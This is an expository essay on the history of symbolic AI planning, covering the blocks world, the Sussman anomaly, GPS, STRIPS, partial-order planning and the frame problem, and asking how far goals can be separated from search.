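# What symbolic planning history shows about keeping objectives separate from search

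## Goals, action models and search: the parts of a symbolic planner

A symbolic planner is a computer program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a present situation to a desired one. The user gives it a list of facts about the situation, an action model (a description of what each action requires and changes) and a goal specification, which determines which outcomes count as success. Researchers have built planners this way since the late 1950s, and the design has outlasted most of the programs. People writing about AI still often assume that an agent's goal and its ability are separate components, so that someone could swap the goal and keep the ability. Planners are a good place to check that assumption because anyone can inspect one and identify its goal.

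Planners belong to symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field for roughly a quarter of a century from the 1950s. The philosopher John Haugeland, who nicknamed it "good old-fashioned AI" in 1985, explained the idea in a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. On this view, intelligence combines a large stock of factual knowledge with a flexible ability to reason from it to conclusions and decisions. Computers seemed capable of both because they can manipulate symbols of any kind, not only numbers. Newell and Simon turned this idea into a hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the 1976 text of their Turing Award lecture. They proposed that a physical symbol system, meaning a machine that stores and transforms structures of symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

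Haugeland came to think the programme was misguided, mostly because nobody in it had a serious idea of how to build perception and skilled movement. Planners do leave out perception and take a description of the world as input. In the example below, a person types in where the blocks are.

### A planning problem with three blocks

The blocks world consists of a table, some toy blocks and a hand that moves one block at a time. Planning researchers used it heavily because, according to Gupta and Nau (1992), it appears to capture several of the difficulties of planning. HACKER, the program described in Sussman's *Progress Report* (1973), wrote and debugged small programs for moving the blocks. The problem known as the Sussman anomaly, which Tate (1975) gives in compact logical notation, starts with block C on block A, and with A and B on the table. The user wants A on B and B on C.

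The initial state is a list of facts, where "clear" means that nothing sits on top:

- on(C, A), on(A, table), on(B, table), clear(C), clear(B)

Any fact missing from the list counts as false, so A is not clear. The action model needs an entry for moving a block onto another block:

- Action: move block x from y onto block z
- Requires: on(x, y), clear(x), clear(z), with x and z different
- Makes true: on(x, z), clear(y)
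- Makes false: on(x, y), clear(z)

A twin entry covers moves to the table, which always has room. The format goes back to the planner that Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, introduced. By convention the action leaves every other fact alone, which is one answer to the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action does not change. The goal is shorter than anything else in the input:

- on(A, B), on(B, C)

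A state satisfies the goal if it contains both facts. The planner starts its search by listing every action whose requirements hold in the initial state. Only C and B are free to move, so the first level of the search tree has three branches.

| First move | Resulting arrangement | Goal facts now true | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | A, B and C all on the table | none | 2 |
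| C from A onto B | C on B; A and B on the table | none | 3 |
| B from the table onto C | B on C, C on A; A on the table | on(B, C) | 4 |

None of the three passes the test, so the planner applies the same procedure to each of them, and then to their successors. If it tries shorter plans before longer ones, it finds the shortest solution, which takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B.

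The last two columns of the table show that counting goal facts can mislead a planner. A planner that preferred the state with more of the goal already in place would start by putting B on C, which is the worst of the three first moves. A would then be under two blocks, and the hand would have to take B off C again to free it. The best first move makes no goal fact true. Three blocks allow only 13 arrangements, so a planner can try them all without judging which branch looks promising, but ten blocks allow 58,941,091.

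### Where the founders drew the line

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow, and the heuristic part uses that representation to find a solution and decide what to do. By their criterion, a program has enough information to solve a problem if the sentences in its memory imply that a certain strategy will solve it. The blocks planner meets this criterion before it starts searching, because the starting facts and the action model (with its convention about unmentioned facts) already imply that the three-move plan works. The heuristic part determines whether the planner finds that plan.

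McCarthy and Hayes isolated the epistemological half by imagining a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that does no searching. An experimenter gives it, step by step, a proof that a strategy will achieve the goal. The program checks each step and, if the proof holds, carries out the strategy. Their more ambitious reasoning program would have to find both the strategy and the proof. They granted that the two halves of the problem interact there, but didn't pursue the interaction because their paper was about representation.

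Goals fall on the epistemological side of this division. The experimenter supplies them, and the program stores them as sentences in the same language as its beliefs about the world. So McCarthy and Hayes separated search from everything else, but they did not separate goals from facts.

Newell and Simon divide a problem differently. They define stating a problem as designating a test for solutions and a generator of candidate solutions, and solving it as generating a candidate that passes the test. In the blocks example, the test is the goal formula, and the generator is the action model together with whatever method chooses the next move. A useful generator can be much harder to find than a test. They illustrated this with chess, where checkmate is simple to recognize but no player, human or machine, had a generator that produced only winning moves.

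Their worked example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. The test is to substitute a number for X and see whether the two sides are equal. A crude generator would propose one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the form an answer must have, X alone on the left and a number on the right, and removes the differences. It subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. A search tree with b branches at each step and a depth of d has on the order of b^d end points. Here b is 1, because this generator produces no wrong steps.

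The generator in this case uses two kinds of information. One is a fixed, built-in set of operations that never change an equation's solution. The other comes from comparing the current expression with the desired form at each step. Newell and Simon remarked that the generator thereby "incorporates some of the tests the solution must satisfy". This is an important concession. Although the definition separates the test from the generator, the generator is efficient because part of the test has moved into it. The test could easily be changed to ask for a whole number X that makes AX + B prime, but subtracting terms from both sides would then be of no use, because the generator's methods are specific to the original kind of test.

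### Newell's knowledge level

McCarthy and Hayes put the goal among the facts. Newell and Simon separated it out as the test, but their generator combines what the actions do with the choice of which to try. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, separated goals, knowledge and search. Engineers already describe a computer at several levels, as circuits, as logic and as a program, and can mostly work at one level without attending to the one below. Newell proposed another level above these, at which an agent consists of goals, possible actions and a body, and processes knowledge. Its behavior follows a single law, the principle of rationality, under which the agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. The law specifies no mechanism. Search, memory and data structures belong to the program level below, which Newell called the symbol level.

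The three-block problem has no search tree at the knowledge level. Newell assumed that an agent knows everything that follows logically from its information, so the agent knows that moving C to the table leads to the goal, and it makes that move. An observer who knows the goal and the facts can predict this move without reading the program.

The following table sets the three accounts side by side.

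| Part of the blocks problem | McCarthy and Hayes | Newell and Simon | Newell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on B, B on C | epistemological | test | goal |
| Action model | epistemological | generator | knowledge |
| Order in which to try moves | heuristic | generator | left to the symbol level |

Newell himself called the knowledge level radically incomplete. It predicts behavior poorly when an agent lacks the time to work out what its knowledge implies, and it may predict nothing when goals conflict. His example was Frank Stockton's story of a princess who must direct her lover to one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and her rival behind the other. Even with a complete account of what she knows and wants, we could not predict which door she would choose.

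Newell's passage on how a goal translates into a program bears most directly on separating goals from search. At the knowledge level, goals are structurally separate from the agent's other knowledge. One level down, Newell says, a goal is "simply more knowledge", made of data structures and processes like any other. It includes the desired state of affairs and the information that this state is desired, along with associated material such as useful methods and records of earlier attempts. Newell thought it hardly mattered whether that associated material was classed as part of the goal or as knowledge of the world. He was probably right for predicting behavior, but the choice matters a good deal to someone who wants to replace the goal, because methods stored with the old goal disappear with it, while methods stored elsewhere remain and may not suit the new one. Newell expected the smooth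 surface of the knowledge level to turn out, from below, to be "a pastiche of interlocked intricate structures". An agent's goal can therefore be distinct in the knowledge-level description without being distinct in its code.

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) wrote that knowledge is easy to distinguish from the procedures that use it, and that the distinction had caused little controversy. From about 1965 to 1980, researchers argued about how much of each a program needed. Some came to believe that intelligence lay mainly in large amounts of specialist knowledge and much less in search. Newell observed that search kept appearing in the knowledge-heavy programs, and that where it did not, the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge the programs had been given.

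### Three meanings of "separate"

A claim that goals are separate from the rest of a system could mean any of the following:

1. The goal is replaceable: someone can exchange it for another with everything else unchanged, and the system still works.
2. The search succeeds without knowledge supplied for that particular goal or domain.
3. The goal as written captures what the user wants, without help from the rest of the system.

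Even with toy blocks, a user can replace the goal without changing the action model or the search program. For example, the user can enter on(C, B) and on(B, A), and the planner will still find a plan. Sussman could add a new kind of goal, a three-block tower, to HACKER with a one-line definition. But the new goal can only use vocabulary that the action model also uses. A user who asks for block A to be red will get no plan, because no entry in the action model changes a color.

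A domain-independent planner accepts any goal and action model in its input language without anyone rewriting or tuning it, but solving the problem in reasonable time without special knowledge is much harder. With 59 million possible arrangements of blocks, a rule such as "never put a block on top of one that still has to move" helps a lot. This rule is search control knowledge, because it concerns which actions to try first or never try rather than what the actions do, and it is specific to stacking. Sussman divided HACKER's knowledge into facts about the problem domain and general programming tricks, and hoped that perhaps fifty tricks would cover nearly all of the general part. Some of his domain facts only define terms, such as what it means for a block to have a clear top, but others are closer to advice, such as that a lack of space on a block may be due to clutter or careless placement.

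The goal in the example consists of two facts about which block is on which, and these may not capture everything the user wants. A plan that shifts C back and forth forty times before building the tower would pass the test. So would a tower standing on a fourth block, D. Sussman's report gives another example, from a part of HACKER that he had not yet coded. The goal is to have A and B both on C, but the routine for placing blocks puts A in the middle of C by default, which leaves no room for B. Sussman chose this default for stability, so the preference for stability was in an action's default setting rather than in any goal. The eventual repair is to amend the goal, adding an instruction to place A towards the edge.

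The same questions are harder to answer for learned systems, and more pressing. Training shapes a neural network's behavior as a whole, and nobody writes a goal formula into a specific place in it, so there may be no part to remove if the goal turns out to be wrong. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes had a version of this worry about programs that someone might evolve by simulated natural selection. They warned that such a program "might get out of control" if it became intelligent and the person responsible for it couldn't tell how it worked.

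## Means-ends analysis: letting the goal choose the actions

A planner can try every move at every step with three blocks, but this becomes impractical with ten. The oldest general remedy is means-ends analysis, in which the planner compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them and considers only actions that reduce it. Newell and Simon's equation solver did this, but its methods suited only one kind of test. The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an attempt to use the same procedure for many kinds of goals, so it is a good first case for checking how much else has to change when the goal changes.

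Newell and Simon developed GPS from 1957 onwards with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation. They wanted to study the mechanisms of problem solving and to model how people solve problems. Their published papers mostly described the program in outline. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) described the individual routines and the storage they used, so a reader can see which parts of the program belonged to the method and which to the task.

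### A worked problem

GPS has three types of goal. A transform goal is to turn one expression into another, a reduce goal is to remove a particular difference between two expressions, and an apply goal is to use a particular operator, which is GPS's term for an action. Each type has its own methods, which work mostly by creating goals of the other types.

Newell's example is an exercise in propositional logic, where the operators are rules for rewriting formulas. The program has to turn R · (¬P ⊃ Q), which reads "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P) · R, which reads "Q or P, and R".

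GPS first compares the two whole formulas. Both are "and" statements containing the same letters, but R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. GPS identifies this as a difference in position and creates a second goal, to reduce it. It then looks up "position" in the table of connections, which lists the operators that a person has judged relevant to each difference. There it finds a rule for swapping two sides, with one version for "or" and another for "and". A quick feasibility check rules out the "or" version because the formula as a whole is an "and". The third goal is to apply the "and" version, which succeeds. The fourth is the original goal again, with a better starting point.

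| Difference found | Operator applied | Formula afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| R is on the wrong side | swap the two sides of an "and" | (¬P ⊃ Q) · R |
| The left part is an "if", not an "or" | rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B" | (P ∨ Q) · R |
| P and Q are in the wrong order | swap the two sides of an "or" | (Q ∨ P) · R |

The second rule produces a double negation, which cancels out. The program uses ten goals to make three rewriting steps and never has to back up.

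GPS also uses a ranking of the differences by difficulty to decide whether a new reduce goal is worth pursuing. In the second round of the example, it compares the wrong connective in the left half with the earlier problem, a wrong position at the top level. The new difference ranks as easier, so GPS goes ahead. If it had ranked as harder, GPS could have rejected the goal.

A GPS user specified a goal as a short list giving its type and the expressions involved. The program expanded this list into a structure of 100 to 150 words of storage, compared with about 30 for a logic formula. Newell defined a goal in GPS as a desired state of affairs together with the means to attain it and the history of previous attempts. His 1980 statement that a goal, at the level of the program, is just more knowledge fairly describes this earlier work. Storing all this together did not make goals harder to replace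 between runs, because the program built the methods and records afresh from the short list, but it would have mattered to anyone who tried to change the goal halfway through a run.

### What people supplied for each task

Newell gave the approximate storage for each part of the program as 4,700 words for the general core, 2,100 for the material on logic, and 900 for the material on a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. Adding logic to the core increased the program's size by nearly half. The core's routines manage goals, match expressions and choose what to try next, and they refer to objects, operators and differences only in the abstract. Everything about a particular kind of problem is in what Newell called a task environment.

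Newell assumed that problems fall into large classes that call for the same facts, heuristics and operations, which together make up a task environment. For logic, the task environment includes the rewriting rules, which are the action model. It also includes search control knowledge: the routine that determines what counts as a difference, the ranking of differences, the table of connections, and the filters that reject unpromising operators. GPS therefore separated general from task-specific material, but kept the description of what actions do together with the knowledge of which ones are worth trying.

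Means-ends analysis links goals to actions through differences, which a person had to invent. Newell wrote that the differences themselves hold no information. A difference is a symbol that the comparison routine produces and the table of connections uses, and its meaning comes half from each. The logic task environment had several comparison routines because Newell and his colleagues were trying to fit the program to records of different people solving problems. The same goal and rules of logic could therefore be paired with different sets of differences, and each set could lead the search in a different direction.

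Within logic, a user could change the goal by entering another pair of formulas and leaving everything else alone. But adding a new kind of task required "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". Newell went through the steps for trigonometric identities. The operators were easy to write down, except for one that simplified expressions (turning x + x into 2x, for example), which had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version of GPS. The task also needed a new table of connections, a new ranking, routines for reading and printing formulas, and some way of doing arithmetic. GPS could handle A × (B + C) but not a sum of unspecified length, so Newell kept to sums with a fixed number of terms. Even the choice between treating the minus sign as an operation on one number or on two affected which other parts the task environment needed. Newell thought trigonometry was almost bound to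 be easy because it resembles logic. He expected chess or puzzles to be much harder, since someone would have to find a way of representing the task that suited GPS.

Newell had already adjusted the supposedly general part of the program for a single puzzle, missionaries and cannibals. Three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the missionaries get eaten if cannibals outnumber them on either bank. The moves did not fit the format of the logic rules, so this task environment included a routine to carry them out and a separate test for the condition about numbers. Some runs also used a different top-level search routine. People who solved the puzzle with physical pieces often did not remember earlier positions, and this routine imitated them by working only from the current one. Newell wrote it in fairly general terms but had never tried it on another task. He used it for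 psychological realism, not because of anything in the goal.

George Ernst and Newell then tried to find out how general GPS could become. Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, discussed the difficulty of representing tasks, and their 1969 book on the project covered eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration, the Tower of Hanoi and a monkey that has to move a box to reach some bananas. The language for describing tasks had to be loose enough to express all of these but rigid enough for GPS's methods to find differences in any description and apply operators to it. Widening the language therefore meant reworking the methods. GPS became broader, but it solved only fairly simple problems of each kind, and people still supplied the differences and their ranking for each task. The goals of all eleven tasks were expressed in one language,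 but its design depended on what the search methods needed.

### STRIPS: relevance without a table

The STRIPS planner of 1970–71 kept GPS's strategy but dropped its hand-made table. Richard Fikes had come to the Stanford Research Institute from Carnegie Mellon in 1969 and knew the GPS tradition well. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled that GPS compared two expressions piece by piece, but their robot's world was a long list of logical statements and its goal was another statement. They therefore had to define what counted as a difference between the world and the goal, and when an action was relevant to reducing it.

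STRIPS, the planner that Nilsson and Fikes built, finds the difference between the current state and the goal with a theorem prover, a program that tries to derive one statement from others. The theorem prover tries to prove the goal from the facts of the current state. If the proof succeeds, the goal already holds. If it fails, the statements left over in the unfinished proof are the difference. STRIPS then searches each action's add list, the facts that the action makes true, for the kinds of fact that the proof lacks. For each candidate, the theorem prover tests whether the added facts would allow the proof to continue, which also fills in details such as which box to push and where. The chosen action's requirements become the next subgoal, and the process repeats until STRIPS reaches an action whose requirements already hold.

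In one STRIPS example, the robot is at a, and boxes 1, 2 and 3 are at b, c and d. The goal is to have all three boxes in the same place, wherever that is. One line of the unfinished proof uses the fact that box 1 is already at b, so it still needs boxes 2 and 3 to be at b. Pushing box 2 to b is relevant because the push action's add list includes the box's new position. The robot has to be at c to push box 2, so going to c is also relevant, and the robot can do this at once. STRIPS produces a four-step plan: go to c, push box 2 to b, go to d, push box 3 to b.

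Someone who adds an action to STRIPS only has to describe what it requires and what it changes, and the planner works out which goals it is relevant to. STRIPS could therefore derive much of the search control knowledge that people had written by hand for GPS from the goal and the action model. Nilsson and Fikes tried this on three tasks in a building with a corridor, four rooms, three boxes and a light switch. The tasks had the same initial facts and the same seven actions, and differed only in the goal formula.

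| Goal | Actions in the plan | Nodes on the solution path | Nodes in the whole search tree | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light switch | 6 | 13 | 21 | 113 |
| Push three boxes together | 4 | 9 | 9 | 66 |
| Go to a place in another room | 5 | 11 | 12 | 123 |

The search wasted very little effort, and most of the time went into theorem proving. At this small scale, the goal could be replaced, and the search succeeded without advice written for any particular goal.

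The plan for the light switch is a bit odd, though. The switch is high on a wall, so the robot needs a box to stand on. It goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off again, pushes it to the switch, climbs on and turns on the light. The first climb is pointless, and Nilsson and Fikes put this down to the search's tendency to follow one line in depth. (The actual robot could not climb boxes at all.)

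Dropping the table also lost some of the good sense a person would have put into it. Pushing a box moves the robot too, so the add list for pushing includes the robot's new position. Pushing a box therefore becomes a candidate whenever the robot needs to be somewhere else, whereas a person filling in a table of connections would probably have listed only walking. Unfinished proofs can also suggest circular subgoals. To push an object, the robot must be where the object is, and one way to arrange this is to push the object to the robot. An example in the 1970 technical note on STRIPS raised this problem, and Nilsson and Fikes simply assumed that the program would recognize the circle.

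In a footnote to their 1993 retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson conceded a more basic limit. Matching goals to add lists is "only a heuristic", they wrote, because it ignores the delete lists, which contain the facts that actions make false. An action can supply the missing piece of a proof and also remove a fact that the proof has already used, so this could send the STRIPS search in the wrong direction. Later planners ignore delete lists on purpose, in a technique called delete relaxation, to estimate the distance to the goal quickly.

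### The Sussman anomaly

The three-block problem, in which C starts on A and the goal is A on B and B on C, shows how this happens. If the planner works on A on B first, it moves C to the table to clear A, then puts A on B. To put B on C, it then has to clear B by moving A away, and the delete list for that move contains on(A, B), the half of the goal it has just achieved. If the planner starts with B on C instead, that move leaves A under both other blocks, and the planner has to undo it to move A.

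Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024), a popular account that places the puzzle in Sussman's 1973 dissertation, calls both positions dead ends, which is true only for a planner that never undoes a finished subgoal. STRIPS rechecks the whole goal after applying an action it selected for that goal, so a planner of that type can still reach the tower by a detour.

| Subgoal finished first | Moves | Total |
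|---|---|---|
| A on B | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Neither (shortest plan) | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

In the shortest plan, the first and third moves together get A onto B, and the second gets B onto C. A planner that finishes one subgoal by the quickest route before starting the other cannot produce this plan, whichever subgoal it takes first. Such a planner relies on the linear assumption, which is that the parts of a goal are independent enough for a planner to solve them one after another and join the results.

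HACKER implements the linear assumption in a few lines of code. Sussman's routine for goals joined by "and" works through the parts in the order given. It achieves each part, then protects it so that HACKER can catch a later step that would undo it. It lifts all the protections at the end. Protection only detects the conflict, so HACKER has to find a better plan by debugging. Sussman classed this routine among his general programming tricks, which put the assumption about goals in the part of the program he intended to be domain-independent.

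It also meant that the order of a goal's parts had effects the user might not expect, even though "P and Q" is logically equivalent to "Q and P". Sussman's report mentions a goal with four parts, A on C, D on A, B on C and E on B, which describes two small stacks side by side on C. HACKER gets into trouble with the parts in that order because it has to push a loaded block aside to make room, but another order works. A user who typed in this goal was also specifying what to do first, probably without meaning to.

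### Leaving the order open

HACKER repaired faulty plans after producing them. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed avoiding such faults by not committing to an order of subgoals too early. We usually carry out plans one step at a time, but a planner doesn't have to fix every step's position while planning. Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, stored a plan as a partial ordering, which is a set of actions with a required order between some of them.

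On the three-block problem, a partial-order planner can start with one action for each subgoal, moving A onto B and moving B onto C, and leave their order open. A is not clear, so the planner adds a third action, moving C to the table, which has to come before moving A onto B. Then it checks whether any action would undo a condition that another action needs.

- Moving A onto B means that B is no longer clear, and B has to be clear when the planner moves it onto C. So B onto C must come before A onto B.
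- Moving B onto C means that C is no longer clear, and C has to be clear when the planner moves it to the table. So C to the table must come before B onto C.

The three-move plan is the only order that satisfies these constraints. Without any advice about building towers, the planner derived this order from the delete lists, the part of the action model that STRIPS left out when determining relevance.

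A chart of the field's history in Hendler, Tate and Drummond's *AI Planning* (1990) shows NOAH building on HACKER's work on interacting subgoals. The chart also lists Richard Waldinger, whom Nilsson and Fikes had thanked for contributing to the ideas behind STRIPS. In 1977 Waldinger published a different way to handle interacting subgoals, called goal regression, which keeps the plan's actions in a fixed order but lets the planner insert new ones anywhere.

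Suppose the planner already has a plan to put A on B by moving C to the table and then A onto B. Moving B onto C at the end would require taking A off again. So the planner works out what must be true before the last action for B to be on C afterward. Moving A doesn't affect whether B is on C, so B must already be on C. B and C are both clear at that earlier point, and the planner inserts the move of B onto C there. It then checks that A can still be moved onto B, which it can.

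Nilsson and Fikes had already designed STRIPS to postpone some decisions in 1970. It would apply an action before all the details were settled, whereas NOAH left the order of actions open. In one of their examples, an object only has to be somewhere other than c, so the planner has it pushed from c to an unspecified place. That place is later set to b, because the robot has to be at b for its next job. By 1971, they had set this feature aside for further study.

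In 1987 David Chapman gave partial-order planning a firmer theoretical basis with a planner called TWEAK. He proved that any plan it produces is correct and that it will find a plan if one exists. The proof covers every goal and action model in TWEAK's input language, which is about as strong as domain independence gets. But the proof doesn't limit how long the search takes, and the input language is restrictive. Chapman showed that with richer actions, such as ones whose effects depend on the situation, even checking whether a fact must hold at some point in a partly ordered plan becomes intractable.

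### Which goals come apart

Also in 1987, Richard Korf named the property that linear planners had been relying on. Subgoals are serializable if there is an order in which a solver can always achieve them one at a time without undoing an earlier one. Whether this holds depends on both the actions and how the user has divided up the goal.

With only three blocks, any arrangement that has A on B and B on C must also have C on the table. Adding on(C, table) to the goal therefore doesn't change which outcomes count as success, but it makes a large difference to a linear planner. If the planner takes the three facts from the bottom up, it moves C to the table, puts B on C and then puts A on B, without having to undo anything. Of the six possible orders, this is the only one that works for a planner that takes the quickest route to each fact.

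The planner can also handle the two-part goal well by luck. If it happens to move C to the table before putting B on C, it can then easily put A on B. But putting B on C does not require that move, so means-ends analysis gives the planner no reason to make it. Adding the third fact to the goal and listing it first supplies that reason. In effect, this puts search control knowledge ("build from the bottom") into the goal specification. Both versions of the goal describe the same successful outcomes, so someone who looked only at the goal formulas could easily mistake the extra fact for a harmless redundancy.

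Some goals can't be reached by completing the obvious subgoals one after another, in any order. In the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, someone has to row the boat back, so people repeatedly leave the bank where the goal requires them to be. In Rubik's Cube, which Korf studied, the usual methods for placing the later pieces disturb the earlier ones and then restore them. The input language lets a user state either goal briefly and replace it with another. A linear planner accepts such goals like any others, but its search relies on the goal having parts that it can finish and leave alone.

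## The frame problem: stating what an action does not change

STRIPS and its successors were built on the assumption that an action changes only what its description lists. Ordinary logic doesn't justify this assumption. If we have only a rule that painting a chair makes it blue, we can't deduce that the chair is still in the kitchen afterwards. The first researchers to plan with formal logic therefore had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. The frame problem is the problem of finding a manageable way to do this. It concerns the action model, so in principle it should not depend on the user's goal or on how the planner searches.

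### Planning as theorem proving

STRIPS replaced QA3, a general theorem prover, as the planner on the Stanford Research Institute's robot. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) used QA3 for planning by having it prove that a state exists in which the goal is true. The proof has to produce an example of such a state, and the example contains the plan.

In this scheme, a fact that can change includes the state in which it holds. In Green's example, a box is at b in the starting state s1, so at(box, b, s1) is true. The expression push(box, b, c, s) names the state that results from pushing the box from b to c in state s. An effect axiom connects the two states:

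- For every s: if at(box, b, s), then at(box, c, push(box, b, c, s)).

A second effect axiom covers pushing the box from c to d. The user then asks whether there is a state in which the box is at d. The theorem prover assumes that there isn't and looks for a contradiction, while keeping a record of what the state would have to be:

1. Suppose the box is never at d.
2. Then it is never at c, because a push from c would take it to d. The record now ends with a push from c to d.
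3. Then it is never at b either, because a push from b would take it to c. The record gains an earlier push from b to c.
4. But the box is at b in s1, which is a contradiction. The record is complete: push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s1)).

Read from the inside out, this is the plan. To replace the goal, the user only has to enter a different theorem.

Now suppose there is a second box at e, and the goal is to have the first box at d and the second at e. The same two pushes will do, but the proof fails. The second box was at e in s1, and nothing in the axioms implies that it is still there after a push. The missing piece is a frame axiom, given here in a slightly simpler form than Green's:

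- For every s: if at(u, p, s), and u and v are different objects, then at(u, p, push(v, x, y, s)).

McCarthy and Hayes had found the same gap in their example of a person who looks up a number in the phone book and then dials it. Their premises did not imply that the person still had a telephone after looking in the book. They added the missing conditions by hand and admitted that these were "quite ad hoc".

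### Counting the axioms

Suppose that a robot can go somewhere, push a box or turn on a light, and that we track four kinds of fact.

| Action | Robot's position | Boxes' positions | Light | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | effect | frame | frame | frame |
| Push | effect | effect, plus frame for the other boxes | frame | frame |
| Turn on light | frame | frame | effect | frame |

This small domain needs four effect axioms and nine frame axioms. McCarthy and Hayes noted that with n actions and m facts, someone might have to write nm such conditions. Fifty actions and 200 kinds of fact make 10,000 pairs. If each action changes three kinds of fact, only 150 pairs are effects, and the other 9,850 need frame axioms.

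A new goal can increase the number of frame axioms. If a user wants a red box at d and the model does not yet include color, every action needs a frame axiom for color, even though no action changes it.

### Correct axioms, unusable search

Lee, Tannock and Sims Williams (1993), in *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in artificial intelligence*, distinguished the difficulty of writing all these axioms from the difficulty of reasoning with them. Reasoning with them is the worse problem, since a program could generate many of the axioms automatically. Green explained that a planner of this kind has to re-prove every condition it needs in each state. If a four-step plan relies throughout on ten facts that no step changes, the planner needs up to 40 small proofs that a fact still holds. The theorem prover may repeat this work for many wrong plans while it searches for the right one.

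Frame axioms can also make the search larger, because a theorem prover treats them like any other axiom. Suppose the prover is working backward from the requirement that box 2 is at e. It can apply the frame axiom and infer that it would be enough for box 2 to be at e before someone pushed another box. This is true but useless, and the prover can apply the same axiom again to the new requirement.

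In *Research and Applications* (1970), the final report on a year's work with the robot, Raphael called this way of planning mathematically elegant but extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations, and blamed mainly the frame problem. In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (1970), Raphael added that the system's efficiency was very sensitive to the choice of predicates, the basic terms such as "at" and "on" used to write the axioms.

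Green had already seen this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Several people wrote axioms for it, and many of these versions produced no solution. One successful version, with 13 axioms, describes all three pegs in a single fact. Its axiom for a move restates the untouched peg along with the two that change, so this version needs no separate frame axiom. With these axioms, QA3 easily solved the three-disc puzzle, keeping 25 of the 98 intermediate statements it generated.

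Some of Green's other choices had even less to do with describing the puzzle. One set of axioms allows moves only from one legal position to another. The starting position is legal, so it would be enough to require that every move end in a legal position. Green also required moves to begin in one because the search runs backward from the goal and would otherwise explore positions that can't come up in play. Green mentioned that one could "cheat" by keeping this requirement and dropping the one about how moves end. The axioms would then be incorrect by themselves, but a backward search would still give correct answers.

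QA3's axioms could pass McCarthy and Hayes's test for an adequate representation, since they implied that the right plan would work, and still be useless for finding that plan. This undermines the division McCarthy and Hayes drew between representing the world and searching for a solution. People then rewrote the axioms to suit the theorem prover. Raphael, who wanted to build a complete system, insisted that the frame problem was about finding a practical solution. He compared it to the traveling salesman problem, where simple methods exist but take far too long.

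### The STRIPS assumption

Nilsson and Fikes found two faults in Green's system. It needed explicit frame axioms, and its proofs combined two searches, one for a sequence of actions and one for a proof that some condition holds in a given state. STRIPS separated the two searches. Its theorem prover works only within a single state. Ordinary program code moves from one state to the next by removing the facts on the action's delete list and adding those on its add list, and all other facts carry over without proof.

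Fikes and Nilsson later called this convention the STRIPS assumption. McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested a similar idea in 1969, which was to treat an action like an assignment in a programming language, where setting one variable leaves the others unchanged.

Raphael's figures for a simple robot show how much storage a planner could save by recording only what each action changes. The example has 1,000 facts, six plausible actions in any situation and four steps in a typical plan. The search tree then has around 1,000 states, and describing all of them completely would take about a million entries. If each action changes three facts, storing only the changes takes about 3,000 entries.

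The frame problem was a fault in the action model, and replacing the goal would not have fixed it. Nilsson and Fikes justified their solution by the tedium of proving that facts still hold, not by greater accuracy in describing actions, and said that the new convention could "drastically decrease the search effort required". It became the standard way to write an action model, so a concern about search determined how planners describe the world.

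The convention also changed the effect of an omission. When a frame axiom is missing, the theorem prover can't complete the proof, so the user gets no plan. STRIPS assumes that a fact survives an action unless the delete list includes it, so a missing entry may give the user a plan that doesn't work. Suppose box B2 sits on box B1 and the list of facts includes B2's position, but the action model doesn't account for B2 moving when the robot pushes B1. Plans for moving B1 still come out right, so the omission may go unnoticed for years, until someone enters a goal about B2. The program lets users replace the goal, but the new goal may depend on a part of the action model that no earlier goal had tested.

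Nilsson and Fikes knew that facts derived from other facts caused difficulty. The program can derive from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, but it must delete that fact when either box moves. They therefore divided the vocabulary into basic terms, such as positions, and derived terms. Delete lists had to cover only the basic terms. STRIPS recorded each derived fact with the basic facts it depended on, and could use it only while all of these were still in the list.

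### "Vague and flawed"

In their 1993 retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson described the STRIPS solution to the frame problem as "vague and flawed". They had turned to what they called ad hoc representations because the logic frustrated them and they wanted a planner that worked. They wrote that it took many years for anyone to make the ideas precise.

In the blocks world, adding a true sentence about the initial state can spoil the test for whether a goal has been achieved. In the three-block problem, C starts on A, and nothing is on B. Suppose a user adds the sentence "no block is on B" to the initial facts, and the planner then evaluates moving C onto B. The action deletes on(C, A) and clear(B) and adds on(C, B), but it does not delete the user's sentence. The new description therefore implies both that C is on B and that no block is. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction,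 so a theorem prover could in principle conclude that any goal has been achieved.

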